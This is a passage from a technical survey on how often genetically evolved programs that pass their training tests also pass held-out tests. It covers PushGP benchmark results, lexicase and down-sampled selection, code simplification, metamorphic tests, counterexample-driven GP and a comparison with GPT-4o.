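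The researchers also varied how quickly the multiplication problems mutated, with at least 30 runs at each rate, and found that an intermediate rate worked best. They explain that when the problems change too slowly, circuits that fit those particular problems do well enough to hold back more general ones. When the problems change too quickly, the useful link between harder problems and better circuits is lost.

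To check this explanation, they compared how well circuits did on multiplications that require carrying and on those that do not. A circuit that had memorised individual products should do about equally well on both, while one developing a general method should first master those without carrying, which are easier. Across all possible 6-bit multiplications, they found that circuits did better on those without carrying, as expected if the circuits were developing general methods.

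This is more direct evidence about changing tests than the multiplexer runs, because Füchslin and colleagues varied the rate of change. But the tests also became harder in response to the circuits, so the evidence does not isolate the effect of change alone. The matching blocks also make regular, repeating circuits easy to build, which is a large advantage for multiplication.

### A fixed sample

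A program can also have a low error rate when the training tests never change. In *Runtime Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming in Evolving Boolean Functions*, Dang, Kalkreuth and Opris (2026) evolved programs to compute the AND of n input bits. In Cartesian GP, a program is a network of gates in which one gate's output can feed several others, and some gates may have no effect on the result. They used the simplest version, which keeps one program and replaces it with a mutated copy if the copy scores at least as well. In a stricter variant, the copy must score better.

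Each run drew about n^1.3 random tests at the start, where n is the number of inputs, and kept them throughout. With 50 inputs, that is 162 tests out of about 10^15 possible inputs. There were 30 runs for each number of inputs from 3 to 50. Programs that passed their training tests had low error rates on separate samples of the same size. Using a sample instead of the complete truth table also reduced the number of programs the search had to try.

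As in Lissovoi and Oliveto's analysis of the same target, a program can reach such a low error rate while ignoring most of the input bits. One that uses only eight of the 50 bits is wrong on about 0.4% of inputs and has about a 53% chance of passing all 162 training tests. Passing 162 held-out tests would establish only that a program's error rate is below about 1.8%, at 95% confidence.

The results are very different for XOR of many inputs, or parity. Dang and colleagues proved that if the search can use only XOR gates, and few more of them than necessary, it almost certainly needs exponential time to find a correct program, even with the complete truth table. They did not analyse incomplete training sets for parity because they expected the resulting programs to do no better than guessing.

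A program made only of XOR gates computes the parity of some subset of the inputs, and any wrong subset gives the correct answer on exactly half of all input combinations. With 50 inputs there are 2^50 subsets, and each wrong one passes 162 independent random tests with probability 2^−162. The expected number of wrong subsets that pass is therefore less than 2^−112, so a program that passed would almost certainly be correct. But such a program is hard to find, because the wrong programs all have the same 50% error rate and their scores give the search almost no indication of which one to improve.

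## How often evolved programs pass held-out tests

The programs in the experiments so far mostly computed Boolean functions. For ordinary programs, which work with text, lists and numbers, most of the evidence comes from Helmuth and Spector's 29 introductory programming problems. On some of these, nearly every evolved program that passed the training tests also passed the held-out ones, but on one problem none did.

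### Results on the 29 problems

For each problem, Helmuth and Spector made 100 PushGP runs with each of three ways of choosing parents. Most runs could produce up to 300,000 programs, 1,000 in each of 300 generations. A run succeeded only if its program passed both the training tests and the held-out tests, so

success rate = share of runs that pass the training tests × generalisation rate.

A success rate of 5% over 100 runs could mean that five programs passed the training tests and all five generalised, or that all 100 passed and 95 failed the held-out tests. *MTGP* (2023), a study of GP with additional test cases, therefore reports the generalisation rate separately and treats it as the more important figure. If that rate is low, a user cannot tell whether a program that passes the training tests will work on other inputs.

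Helmuth and Spector do not report how often programs that passed the training tests also passed the held-out tests, but their failure counts give an upper limit. With lexicase selection, 576 of the 2,900 runs succeeded. Five problems each had 20 or more runs that passed the training tests but failed the held-out tests, and five others each had between 10 and 20. There were therefore at least 154 such failures, so at most 79% of the programs that passed the training tests generalised. The table shows these ten problems and, for comparison, two on which PushGP did well.

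| Problem | Score on each test | Runs that passed both sets | Runs that passed only the training tests | Generalisation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number IO (add two numbers) | graded | 98 | 0–2 | at least 98% |
| Replace Space with Newline | graded | 51 | 0–9 | at least 85% |
| Smallest (of four numbers) | right/wrong | 81 | 10–19 | 81–89% |
| Mirror Image (is one list the reverse of another?) | right/wrong | 78 | 10–19 | 80–89% |
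| String Lengths Backwards (print the lengths of a list of strings, last first) | graded | 66 | 10–19 | 78–87% |
| Median (of three numbers) | right/wrong | 45 | 20 or more | at most 69% |
| Negative To Zero (replace negative numbers in a list with 0) | graded | 45 | 20 or more | at most 69% |
| Last Index of Zero (find the last 0 in a list) | graded | 21 | 20 or more | at most 51% |
| Digits (print a number's digits, last first) | graded | 7 | 10–19 | 27–41% |
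| Compare String Lengths (does each of three strings exceed the one before in length?) | right/wrong | 7 | 20 or more | at most 26% |
| Small Or Large (is a number below 1,000, or at least 2,000?) | graded | 5 | 20 or more | at most 20% |
| Super Anagrams (does one word contain all the letters of another?) | right/wrong | 0 | 14 | 0% |

Even the low rates are far higher than guessing would achieve. A program that answered by coin flip would pass 1,000 yes-or-no held-out tests with probability 2^−1,000, yet seven programs for Compare String Lengths and 78 for Mirror Image passed that many.

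The number of training tests does not explain the differences. Number IO had only 25, while Super Anagrams had 200 and a rate of 0%. Helmuth and Spector wrote a solution to Super Anagrams by hand within the limits they had set for evolved programs, so PushGP could express one. However, the 0% rate comes from only 14 programs. If the true rate were 19%, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the 14 generalised.

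All five problems that Helmuth and Spector scored only as right or wrong are among the ten with the most failures. They take this as a sign that such scoring makes it hard to evolve general programs. The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because a problem could have ten failures only if at least ten runs passed its training tests. At least 14 problems met that condition. If exactly 14 did, a random ten of them would include all five right/wrong problems about one time in eight.

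### Testing the luck explanation

Compare String Lengths is a good problem for checking whether the failing programs passed the training tests by luck. The program receives three strings and must return true if the second is longer than the first and the third is longer than the second. A program that guessed by coin flip would pass all 100 training tests with probability 2^−100. At 300,000 programs per run, that would happen about once in 4 × 10^24 runs.

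About two-thirds of the correct answers are false, so guessing false more often than true works slightly better than flipping a coin. But a program that guessed false two-thirds of the time would still pass the training tests in fewer than one run in 10^21. At least 20 of the 100 runs produced a program that passed the training tests and then failed the held-out tests, so pure luck cannot explain why those programs passed the training tests.

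A program with a small mistake passes far more easily. Helmuth (2015), in *General Program Synthesis from Examples Using Genetic Programming with Parent Selection*, lists how the tests for each problem were made up. The training set for Compare String Lengths contains:

- 25 edge cases, such as empty strings and strings of equal length
- 25 triples of strings sorted by length
- 50 random triples.

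The held-out set has 700 random triples, 200 sorted triples and 100 triples in which all three strings are the same.

Suppose a program correctly checks that the second string is longer than the first, but only checks that the third is at least as long as the second. It gives a wrong answer when the last two strings have equal lengths and the first is shorter. This happens in about 1% of triples of random strings of 1 to 49 characters, and in about 3% of the sorted triples, assuming Helmuth drew random strings and then put them in order.

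Only three of the edge cases can reveal this mistake, and each does so only when the odd string out is shorter than the two equal ones, which happens about half the time. The program passes every test in about 4% of training sets. On the held-out tests, it would give about 13 wrong answers in 1,000 and have about a two in a million chance of passing them all.

A program that makes the opposite mistake, accepting equal lengths for the first two strings, would always fail in training, because every training set includes two empty strings followed by a longer one, and the program would wrongly return true. The edge cases therefore reveal this mistake much more reliably than the other, although the two are equally common on random strings.

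In 100 runs, the mistake about the last two strings would go undetected in only about four training sets, so other mistakes must have caused some of the 20 or more failures. Helmuth and Spector report how many programs failed but not which inputs they failed on, so their results do not show what those other mistakes were.

Luck may still have helped with the last few tests. If a program gets 90 of the 100 tests right and its answers to the other ten are effectively random, it passes them all with probability 2^−10, or about one in 1,000. A run creates 1,000 programs in every generation, many of them altered copies of programs that already do well, so it could easily try that many variations. Such a program would be wrong on about half of the inputs resembling those last ten tests. If these inputs made up a tenth of the held-out set, it would fail about 50 of the 1,000 tests, whereas the program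 with the small mistake would fail about 13. The number of held-out tests each program failed would help to distinguish these explanations, but the number of programs that passed or failed the whole set does not.

### Small mistakes and large held-out sets

Rare inputs are not the only reason that a program can pass in training and fail later. The held-out set is usually ten times as large as the training set, so it also detects programs with low error rates that the training tests tend to miss. If both sets are random samples from the same distribution, the chances of passing are:

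| Error rate | Passes 100 training tests | Passes 1,000 held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 3% | 5% | almost 0% |

In both the training and held-out sets for Median, 10% of the tests have three equal numbers, 30% have two equal numbers and 60% have random numbers. A difference in composition therefore cannot explain why at least 20 programs passed the training set but failed the held-out set. Programs with error rates of around 0.5% could produce this result, and a user might find many of them good enough.

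The held-out tests for Small Or Large are deliberately concentrated on a few inputs. The program must print "small" for numbers below 1,000, "large" for numbers of 2,000 or more, and nothing for numbers in between. The training tests include every number from 995 to 1,004, so a program must place the boundary at exactly 1,000 to pass them. The held-out set also always includes every number from 1,005 to 1,019, but the training set may include none of these.

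A program that wrongly printed "small" for those 15 numbers would pass about 95% of training sets and always fail the held-out tests. Its error rate on numbers drawn evenly from −10,000 to 10,000, the full range for this problem, would be 0.075%. Failing the held-out tests proves that a program has a mistake, but not that the mistake would matter much in use.

### Few possible outputs

Helmuth and Spector scored the text that programs printed for Small Or Large by edit distance, so it is not one of the five right/wrong problems. But its only correct outputs are "small", "large" and nothing, which suggests that the number of possible outputs may matter more than the type of score.

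Experiments with grammar-guided GP, which uses a formal grammar to keep every program valid, gave similar results. Lexicase selection overfitted mainly on problems with few possible outputs, such as true or false. On one such problem, it also produced more complex programs than the other selection methods, with more lines of code, branches and loops.

A likely reason is that lexicase selection can reward a program for passing a single test that most others fail. If the only possible answers are true and false, the program may have passed by accident. Its descendants can then combine several accidental passes by adding branches for particular cases. When a test has thousands of possible answers, an accidental pass is much rarer, so a program that passes a difficult test has more likely found something useful.

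Answers to Median and Smallest can range from −100 to 100, but the correct one is always among the inputs, so a program has far fewer plausible answers to choose from. A program for Median that always prints the first number gets about half of the training tests right, partly because many of those tests contain equal numbers.

Helmuth and Spector also tried implicit fitness sharing on the Smallest problem. This version of tournament selection gives programs more credit for passing tests that few others pass. It succeeded in 98 of 100 runs, so at least 98% of the programs that passed the training tests generalised, compared with at most 89% under lexicase selection. Smallest was the only problem on which fitness sharing did significantly better than both alternatives, and much of its advantage over lexicase selection came from better generalisation.

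A small number of possible outputs cannot explain every failure, however. Negative To Zero requires a whole list as its answer, and the answer to Last Index of Zero can be any of 50 positions. For each problem, at least 20 programs passed the training tests but did not generalise.

### Six search methods on list tasks

Scoring answers only as right or wrong does not always lead to poor generalisation. In *Iterative Genetic Improvement*, Yuan and Banzhaf (2022) scored programs this way on 200 list-processing tasks, and most of the programs that passed the training tests also passed 100 held-out tests.

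The researchers created each task by generating a random program with 10 to 15 parts, running it on random inputs and recording 100 examples of its behaviour. Six search methods then had one hour each to find a program that matched all the examples. Two were versions of their own method, which starts with one program and evolves sets of edits to it. The others were standard genetic programming and three methods that repeatedly alter a single program.

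| Method | Tasks solved on the training tests | Solutions that passed the held-out tests | Generalisation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis–Hastings sampling | 24 | 23 | 96% |
| Evolved edits, beam search | 141 | 133 | 94% |
| Evolved edits, linear GP | 136 | 122 | 90% |
| Standard GP | 65 | 57 | 88% |
| Iterated hill climbing | 80 | 68 | 85% |
| Simulated annealing | 62 | 51 | 82% |

The ranking is weak evidence of which method generalises best. Each method ran only once per task, and the rates cover different tasks because each method solved a different set. Metropolis–Hastings sampling has the highest rate but solved only 24 tasks, which Yuan and Banzhaf describe as relatively easy. With so few solutions, its true rate could plausibly be from 80% to 99%. It is clearer that the beam-search version of their method solved more than twice as many tasks as standard GP without a lower generalisation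 rate, so it did not gain its advantage by overfitting.

The way they made the tasks also favours generalisation, because the target programs came from the same language that the search used. Functions that are common among random programs in that language were therefore also more likely to be targets. Helmuth and Spector took their problems from textbooks, so their targets may not be functions that random Push programs tend to compute.

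### Predicting generalisation without more correct answers

Held-out tests need correct answers, which a user may have to work out by hand. In *A generalizability measure for program synthesis with genetic programming*, Sobania and Rothlauf (2021) propose using extra inputs without supplied answers to estimate whether a program will generalise.

Their method keeps searching after the first program passes the training tests and collects other passing programs with different code. It then runs them all on random inputs and groups the programs that give the same output on every input. The estimate is the share of programs in the largest group. If 20 programs pass and the largest group has 14, the estimate is 70%.

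The idea works if correct programs agree while wrong ones fail in different ways. Sobania and Rothlauf found that the estimates were accurate on several standard problems. But programs from the same run are often related, and a mistake in a common ancestor can survive in most of its descendants. Those descendants would then agree on the wrong answers, and the estimate would be too high. Chan and Cotterell's system had a similar weakness, because it could settle on a wrong group.

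Agreement also does not reveal mistakes on inputs that the random sample misses. If all 20 programs give the same wrong answer for an empty list, they will agree whether or not the sample contains one. The method can save work when correct answers are hard to obtain, but a few tests with known answers can reveal shared mistakes that agreement cannot.

### A harder suite and language models

*Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 54 papers that used the 29-problem suite and found that evolutionary methods had solved most of its problems. A problem counts as solved if any run succeeds, so this is weak evidence of how often passing programs generalise. *PSB2* (Helmuth and Kelly, 2021) introduced 25 harder problems from programming challenges and college courses.

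Hernandez and colleagues used these 25 problems to compare PushGP with GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. In one part of the experiment, both received only examples of inputs and correct outputs. They made 100 PushGP runs and asked GPT-4o for 100 programs on each problem, first with 200 examples and then with 50. These are some of the success rates:

| Problem | PushGP, 200 examples | PushGP, 50 examples | GPT-4o, 200 examples | GPT-4o, 50 examples |
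|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fizz Buzz | 82% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Substitution Cipher | 77% | 80% | 29% | 41% |
| Middle Character | 75% | 70% | 9% | 34% |
| Twitter | 56% | 42% | 11% | 22% |
| GCD (greatest common divisor) | 14% | 9% | 95% | 96% |
| Spin Words | 0% | 0% | 52% | 80% |
| Square Digits | 0% | 15% | 70% | 60% |

With 200 examples, PushGP solved 17 problems at least once and GPT-4o solved 15. With 50 examples, each solved 14. PushGP's drop is smaller than it looks, because the four problems it no longer solved had each produced at most three successes in 100 runs, and Square Digits went from no successes to 15.

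Fewer examples sometimes helped GPT-4o too. On Spin Words, which requires reversing every word of five or more letters, its success rate rose from 52% to 80%. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a long list of examples can be more text than the model can handle or can make the important information harder to pick out.

These success rates do not show how many programs passed the training tests and then failed the held-out tests. The two systems also fail in different ways. PushGP keeps searching until a program passes every training test or the run ends, whereas GPT-4o wrote one program per request and could not test it, so many of its failures may have been on examples it had already seen. The CodeARC figures for o3-mini suggest that at most 58% of the first attempts that passed all ten examples also passed the more thorough check.

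A language model's training data may also include a solution to the problem. *Choose Your Programming Copilot* (2021), which compared GP with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, points out that many of these problems are common exercises with solutions in public code. A model that has learned such a solution can write a correct program from very few examples. GPT-4o solved 13 problems when Hernandez and colleagues gave it a description of each task but no examples, and on ten of those problems at least 99% of its programs were correct. A language model's success on held-out tests therefore reflects what it learned from other code as well as what it could infer from the examples.

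When given both descriptions and 200 examples, GPT-4o solved more problems, reaching 18. PushGP solved five that GPT-4o did not, so together they solved 23 of the 25. Current language models are much stronger than GPT-4o, and these results do not show how they would compare with PushGP.

### A reassessment of lexicase selection

The PushGP runs in that comparison used down-sampled lexicase selection, which scores programs on only some of the training tests in each generation. In *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025) asked whether the older tournament method would do just as well with down-sampling. They tested both methods on symbolic regression, using three artificial problems and four real datasets, with 30 runs for each combination of settings.

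Generalisation was measured as a program's error on the held-out data minus its error on the training data. This gap usually shrank when each generation used only a tenth of the training data, especially for tournament selection. Tournament selection then performed about as well as the other method and was considerably faster. On the smallest problems, however, using less data made little difference or gave worse results.

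These findings may not apply to programs that must be exactly right. Symbolic regression has continuous outputs, so it avoids the problem of having only a few possible answers. Geiger and colleagues also note that earlier studies of program synthesis found that combining random down-sampling with lexicase selection reduced overfitting little or not at all.

### Why rates from different suites are not comparable

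Yuan and Banzhaf used 100 held-out tests, while Helmuth and Spector usually used 1,000 or more. Standard GP therefore may not generalise better than PushGP, even though Yuan and Banzhaf's figure for standard GP is 88% and the limit for PushGP is 79%.

Suppose half of the programs a search returns are correct and the other half have an error rate of 0.2%. The measured generalisation rate of these same programs would be 91% with 100 random held-out tests, 57% with 1,000 and 51% with 2,000.

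The choice of inputs matters as much as their number. Sum of Squares, another of Helmuth and Spector's problems, takes a whole number from 1 to 100 as input. It has 50 training tests and 50 held-out tests, and on average about 40% of the held-out tests repeat a training input. On Small Or Large, by contrast, the held-out set always contains 80 numbers close to the two boundaries, and most of them need not appear in training.

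Averages can also cover different sets of problems. *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (2018) reports that 79.9% of the programs that passed the training tests generalised perfectly, averaged over the 18 problems that its search method solved. The 79% limit for PushGP pools all the passing programs, so problems with many successful runs count for more, and it includes the 14 failures on Super Anagrams.

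Some benchmarks do not separate training tests from held-out tests. *Fully Autonomous Programming using Iterative Multi-Agent Debugging with Large Language Models* (2025) used the training tests of the 25-problem suite to choose among programs and the held-out tests to report results. It could not do this with its other benchmark, HumanEval-X, which has no comparable split. A success rate measured on the same tests used to choose a program is not a generalisation rate.

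ProgramBench, the benchmark used in *SpecFirst* (2026), differs even more. An AI agent must recreate 200 command-line tools, including the database program SQLite, using each tool's documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The agent can find the correct output for any input it chooses, so there is no fixed training set. Half of the tasks have at least 770 hidden tests, and on average these tests run 79.7% of the lines in the original program. A program that passed them all could still behave incorrectly where the original relies on the remaining fifth of its code.

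## Experiments that change the rate of generalisation

Generalisation rates from different suites are little help in explaining why some evolved programs generalise and others do not. Researchers can learn more from a controlled experiment, in which they change one thing, keep the problems and held-out tests the same, and measure whether the rate changes. They have deleted code from finished programs, varied which training tests the search uses in each generation, and added new kinds of test.

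### Deleting code from finished programs

Evolved programs usually contain code that they do not need to pass their tests. Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, deleted such code with a simple procedure:

1. Remove a few randomly chosen pieces of the program.
2. Run what is left on every training test.
3. Keep the shorter program if its error on every test is exactly the same as before. Otherwise go back to the previous version.
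4. Repeat, for 10,000 steps in all.

This is easy in Push, where any sequence of instructions is a valid program. The 10,000 steps take as many program evaluations as ten generations with a population of 1,000, or about 3% of a 300-generation run.

The researchers started from 899 programs for 24 problems, all of which passed their training tests. Nearly all came from the lexicase runs of the original 29-problem study. They tried five versions of the procedure and ran each one 100 times on every program, because random deletions can lead to different results. One version works on the program itself and can also remove brackets. The other four switch off genes in the list from which PushGP builds the program. Some of these can also switch a gene back on, or replace an instruction with one that does nothing.

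Most programs shrank to half their original size or less. The roughly 449,000 simplified programs divide as follows:

| | Simplified program fails held-out tests | Simplified program generalises |
|---|---|---|
| Original program failed held-out tests | 102,617 | 53,787 |
| Original program generalised | 3,735 | 289,265 |

Simplifying an evolved program that failed to generalise fixed it 34% of the time, while simplifying one that already generalised broke it 1.3% of the time. Overall, simplification raised the generalisation rate from 65% to 76%.

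Those totals give most weight to problems with many passing programs, such as Number IO and Smallest, with 100 each. The rate of generalisation rose or stayed the same on every problem except Double Letters, and the largest gain was about 25%, on Median. The rate could not rise on some problems, such as Count Odds, where all eight programs already generalised.

The number of starting programs also makes it possible to calculate generalisation rates, many of which the original results gave only as upper limits. On Median, 45 of the 93 programs that passed the training tests generalised, or 48%. On Compare String Lengths, seven of 60 did, or 12%.

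Double Letters had only six starting programs, and simplification left five of them as good as before. Of the sixth program's 100 simplified versions, only 37 generalised when the procedure worked on the program itself, and only 45 when it used the most basic gene-based method. The versions that failed had presumably lost code that they needed for inputs missing from the training tests.

### Why shorter programs did better

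Failing programs that ended up with fewer than about 25 instructions, constants and blocks were much more likely to become general than those that stayed large. Helmuth and colleagues suspect that the large programs contain many pieces, each fitted to a few tests.

Shortening a program does not by itself make it generalise better. Deleting code that has no effect on any input leaves the program computing the same function, so it generalises exactly as well. Earlier GP researchers mostly simplified programs with algebraic rules that preserve the function, so their simplifications could not change the generalisation rate. The 2017 procedure can change it because it compares outputs only on the training tests.

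Suppose a program correctly returns the larger of x and y, except that extra code makes it return 0 whenever x is 57. If no training test has x = 57, the simplification procedure can delete that code, which makes the program correct. But if a training test requires a special case, deleting the case would change the program's error on that test, and the procedure would put it back. Simplification therefore cannot remove the stored answers from a lookup program.

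The experiment therefore tests where the mistakes are. In about a third of the attempts on failing programs, deletion alone was enough, so the mistake was in code the program did not need for its training tests. In the rest, the mistake may have been in code the program did need, or the random deletions may have missed the right piece.

The procedure could equally delete useful code, as it did on Double Letters. This was rare, which suggests that when evolved code changes a program's behaviour only on inputs outside the training tests, the change is usually for the worse.

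The link between final size and success is weaker evidence. Easy problems tend to have short solutions and may also be easier to generalise on, which would produce the same pattern. Of the five versions of the procedure, the one that gave the smallest programs had the worst average rank for generalisation, although the differences between the versions were not significant. The bound based on |H| does not explain the improvement either, because it is too loose for programs of these lengths.

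### Using fewer tests in each generation

Langdon's multiplexer runs used new tests for every tournament but had no comparison group with a fixed sample. Helmuth and Spector (2021) provided comparisons for ordinary programming problems in *Problem-solving benefits of down-sampled lexicase selection*. Their system drew a random part of the training tests in each generation and chose parents using only those tests. Every run had the same budget of program executions, so one that used a quarter of the tests could last four times as many generations. Whenever a program passed the current sample, the system ran it on the full training set, and the run ended only if it passed every test. They simplified the program before running the held-out tests.

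These are some of the results for 100 runs per problem, with all the tests or a random quarter of them:

| Problem | Successes, all tests | Successes, a quarter | Generalisation rate, all tests | Generalisation rate, a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Word Lines | 61 | 91 | 100% | 98% |
| Syllables | 38 | 64 | 97% | 96% |
| Double Letters | 19 | 50 | 95% | 98% |
| Digits | 19 | 28 | 66% | 60% |
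| Median | 55 | 69 | 57% | 69% |
| Compare String Lengths | 32 | 51 | 49% | 61% |
| Small Or Large | 7 | 22 | 32% | 42% |

Over all 26 problems tried from the suite, down-sampling produced more programs that passed the training tests, and they were about as likely to generalise as those evolved with all the tests. Successes rose from 1,000 to 1,230. Dividing each problem's successes by its generalisation rate gives the number of runs that passed the training tests, which rose from about 1,150 to about 1,400. The overall generalisation rate was therefore 87% with all the tests and 88% with a quarter of them.

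No single problem showed a significant difference in generalisation, but 100 runs can easily be too few to detect a difference of ten percentage points. Generalisation improved by 10 to 12 points on Median, Compare String Lengths and Small Or Large. All three have few plausible outputs, and lexicase selection tends to overfit on such problems. This pattern is only suggestive, because the problems were grouped after the results were known.

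Helmuth and Spector also tested why more programs passed. If long lines of descent were the reason, using the saved computation for a larger population should have helped less than using it for more generations. Across three sample sizes and 12 problems, the larger population was significantly better in two of 36 comparisons and significantly worse in four. The average success rates were similar, so the improvement came from the number of programs the search examined.

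Another possibility was that a changing set of tests keeps the population adaptable. An experiment to check this ran every program on all the tests but used a different random tenth of them to choose each parent, so every test counted in every generation. On Double Letters and Vector Average, this did about as well as changing the sample once per generation. On Scrabble Score, it succeeded 90 times out of 100, against 19 when the sample changed once per generation. This result counts against the idea that changing the sample between generations helps in itself, though the method is not a better one, because it used ten times as many program executions.

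A further experiment seems to contradict this, but it mixes the effect of changing the tests with the effect of requiring programs to pass more of them. Runs that kept the same ten random tests throughout did far worse than runs that drew a new tenth of the training set in each generation, succeeding 13 times against 99 on Mirror Image and 40 times against 99 on Smallest. The runs with fixed tests ended as soon as a program passed those ten, while the others had to find a program that passed at least 100. Because these problems are easy, most of the failed runs with fixed tests probably found a program that passed the ten tests but did not generalise.

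The smallest samples come close to Langdon's idea of a single changing test. On four problems, including Replace Space with Newline, each generation used one test out of 100, and all 100 runs succeeded on each problem. On Compare String Lengths, only four runs finished in a reasonable time, and none succeeded. The answers to this problem are true or false, so if the programs in a population are guessing, about half of them pass any one test. The system then has to run all of those programs on the full training set.

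### Choosing the sample

To find tests that different programs pass, Boldi and colleagues run ten of the 1,000 parents on all 200 training tests. The distance between two tests is the number of those parents that pass one but not the other. Their system picks the first test at random, then repeatedly adds the test that is farthest from its nearest already chosen test. Updating the distances every ten generations uses very little of the budget.

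The samples chosen this way were full of hand-written edge cases, although the system was not told which tests these were. On the Small Or Large problem, it favoured numbers near the two boundaries and numbers between 0 and 1,000.

In PushGP, informed sampling had significantly higher success rates than random sampling on three of eight problems: Count Odds, Fizz Buzz and Scrabble Score. Generalisation rates did not improve in the same way. On Small Or Large, 95% of the passing programs generalised when each generation used a random 5% of the tests, compared with 71% to 80% for the four versions of informed sampling and 71% with no sampling. In a grammar-guided GP system, the rates on this problem were 57% with random sampling, 56% to 66% with informed sampling and 47% with no sampling. Random sampling again did better than no sampling, which supports the hint in Helmuth and Spector's results.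 But all the runs on a problem shared one training set and one held-out set, so a peculiarity of either would have affected every run.

The case for changing samples is stronger when programs predict a number and can be slightly wrong. Gonçalves (2016) found in *An Exploration of Generalization and Overfitting in Genetic Programming* that selecting different subsets of the training data during the search could avoid overfitting and improve generalisation. Noise may explain the difference. A formula can nearly always reduce its error on a fixed set of measurements slightly by fitting their random errors, and changing the data removes much of the benefit of doing so. In contrast, the programming problems have exact answers, and the search stops when the error reaches zero.

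The programs in Gonçalves's experiments were also considerably smaller. Changing the samples may therefore have worked partly by preventing surplus code from building up, but the two effects are hard to separate.

### Tests that need no correct answers

A tester who doesn't know the correct output for an input may still know how the outputs for two inputs should be related. For example, the sine of x must equal the sine of x + 2π. Software testers call this a metamorphic relation, and they can check it on any number of random inputs without working out the correct answers.

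*MTGP* added such checks to GP on three problems. In Grade, a program receives a student's score and the thresholds for each letter grade, and raising the score must never lower the grade. In Count Odds, adding 2, 4 and 6 to the end of a list must not change the number of odd values, while adding 1, 3 and 5 must increase it. In Small Or Large, increasing the number must never move the output from "large" towards "small". The system runs a program on a random input, alters the input, runs the program again and treats the comparison as another pass-or-fail test. Lexicase selection can use these tests alongside ordinary ones.

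A relation alone is not enough to specify a program. One that gives every student a B satisfies both relations for Grade, and one that returns twice the number of odd values satisfies both for Count Odds. The experiments therefore combined relations with tests that had known answers, which the researchers call labelled tests. They made 100 runs for each setting, with enough metamorphic tests to bring the total to 200. When there were already 200 labelled tests, they added 800 metamorphic ones. These are the generalisation rates on 1,000 held-out tests:

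| Labelled tests | Count Odds, without / with relations | Grade, without / with relations | Small Or Large, without / with relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 65% / 63% | 5% / 19% | 2% / 12% |
| 50 | 78% / 81% | 14% / 20% | 14% / 32% |
| 100 | 91% / 97% | 28% / 39% | 38% / 34% |
| 200 | 98% / 100% | 48% / 62% | 48% / 62% |

With fewer than 200 labelled tests, the relations raised the rate in seven of nine settings. Only three of those gains are clearly larger than chance would produce with 100 runs: Grade with 25 labelled tests, and Small Or Large with 25 and 50.

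Each added labelled test raised the generalisation rate much more than each added metamorphic test. On Small Or Large, increasing the labelled tests from 25 to 200 without using metamorphic relations raised the rate from 2% to 48%. Adding 175 metamorphic tests to the first 25 labelled tests raised it only to 12%, slightly less than adding another 25 labelled tests did.

Metamorphic tests can raise the generalisation rate just by rejecting wrong programs that would otherwise have ended the run. On Small Or Large with 25 labelled tests, adding them reduced the share of runs that found a passing program from 94% to 58%. But the number of correct programs rose from two to seven, so the extra tests did more than reject wrong programs. On Count Odds, the search found fewer correct programs with metamorphic tests than without them at each of the three smaller sizes of labelled test set, for example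 35 instead of 46 with 50 labelled tests.

Some mistakes break a relation but are still hard to find. The program from the previous section that is wrong only for the numbers from 1,005 to 1,019, where it prints "small", violates the relation because it prints nothing for 1,002 and "small" for 1,010. But a test exposes the mistake only if it pairs a number from 1,000 to 1,004 with one from 1,005 to 1,019, and random pairs will almost never do that.

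### Searching for an input that fails

Instead of waiting for a random test to expose a mistake, Błądek and colleagues have their solver look for one, a method they call counterexample-driven GP. The user writes a specification, a formula that the output must satisfy for every allowed input. For the larger of two whole numbers x and y, with output o, it is

o ≥ x and o ≥ y and (o = x or o = y).

The search starts with no tests at all. One round then goes like this:

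1. GP produces the program IF(y ≥ x, x, y), which returns the smaller number.
2. The system combines the program with the specification and has the solver look for values of x and y that violate it. The solver returns x = −1, y = 0, where the program gives −1.
3. The solver works out an output that would satisfy the specification on this input, which is 0. The system then has it look for a second such output. There is none, so 0 is the only correct answer.
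4. The system adds the input (−1, 0) with the output 0 to the training tests, and the next generation is selected on the enlarged set.

A program that always returns y passes this test. If GP sends it to the solver, the solver finds a counterexample, such as x = 1, y = 0, which is added to the test set. A program that always returns the same input can then no longer pass every test. When GP produces IF(x ≥ y, x, y), the solver shows that no counterexample exists, and the run ends.

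This last step is a proof. The solver analyses the program's code and the specification as formulas instead of running the program on examples, so the conclusion covers infinitely many pairs of numbers. It requires no held-out tests and holds regardless of how many programs the search tried.

The proof shows only that the program meets the specification. If the specification is just a list of tests written as a formula, a successful check by the solver proves only that the program passes those tests. A looser formula can also accept unwanted programs. In one string problem, the examples turn "Nancy FreeHafer" into "Dr. Nancy". Błądek and colleagues describe their specification as requiring that the first word of the output is "Dr." and the second is the first word of the input. Taken literally, these conditions also allow "Dr. Nancy FreeHafer".

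### How well counterexamples guide the search

Błądek and colleagues tested the method on small integer and string problems, with 25 runs of up to an hour for each setting. A run succeeded only if the solver proved its program correct. On the 13 string problems, average success rates ranged from 54% to 82%, depending on the settings.

To test whether the counterexamples themselves helped, they also made runs that added a random input at that point instead. They did this only for the integer problems, because random strings rarely meet the string problems' input conditions. Among 28 settings ranked by success rate, the best setting with counterexamples had an average rank of 4.6, and the best with random inputs had 16.6. Random inputs fell further behind as the number of input variables grew. The researchers think random inputs are especially likely to miss special cases, such as a list whose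 values are all equal.

The system worked best when it sent programs to the solver once they passed 75% of the current tests. If it waited for a program that passed all of them, the search could get stuck on one hard test and go many generations without gaining a new test. If it sent every program, it collected many tests that checked the same thing.

Each check took between 0.03 and 0.35 seconds on average, and occasionally up to 30 seconds. Specialised synthesizers that do not use evolution were far faster on the integer problems. One took 0.4 seconds on average and another less than 0.01 seconds. However, their programs grew much longer as the number of inputs increased, and the faster synthesizer solved only two of the 13 string problems.

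The larger obstacle is that many programs cannot be proved correct automatically. Push allows unrestricted loops and recursion, and no procedure can decide for every program in such a language whether it meets a specification.

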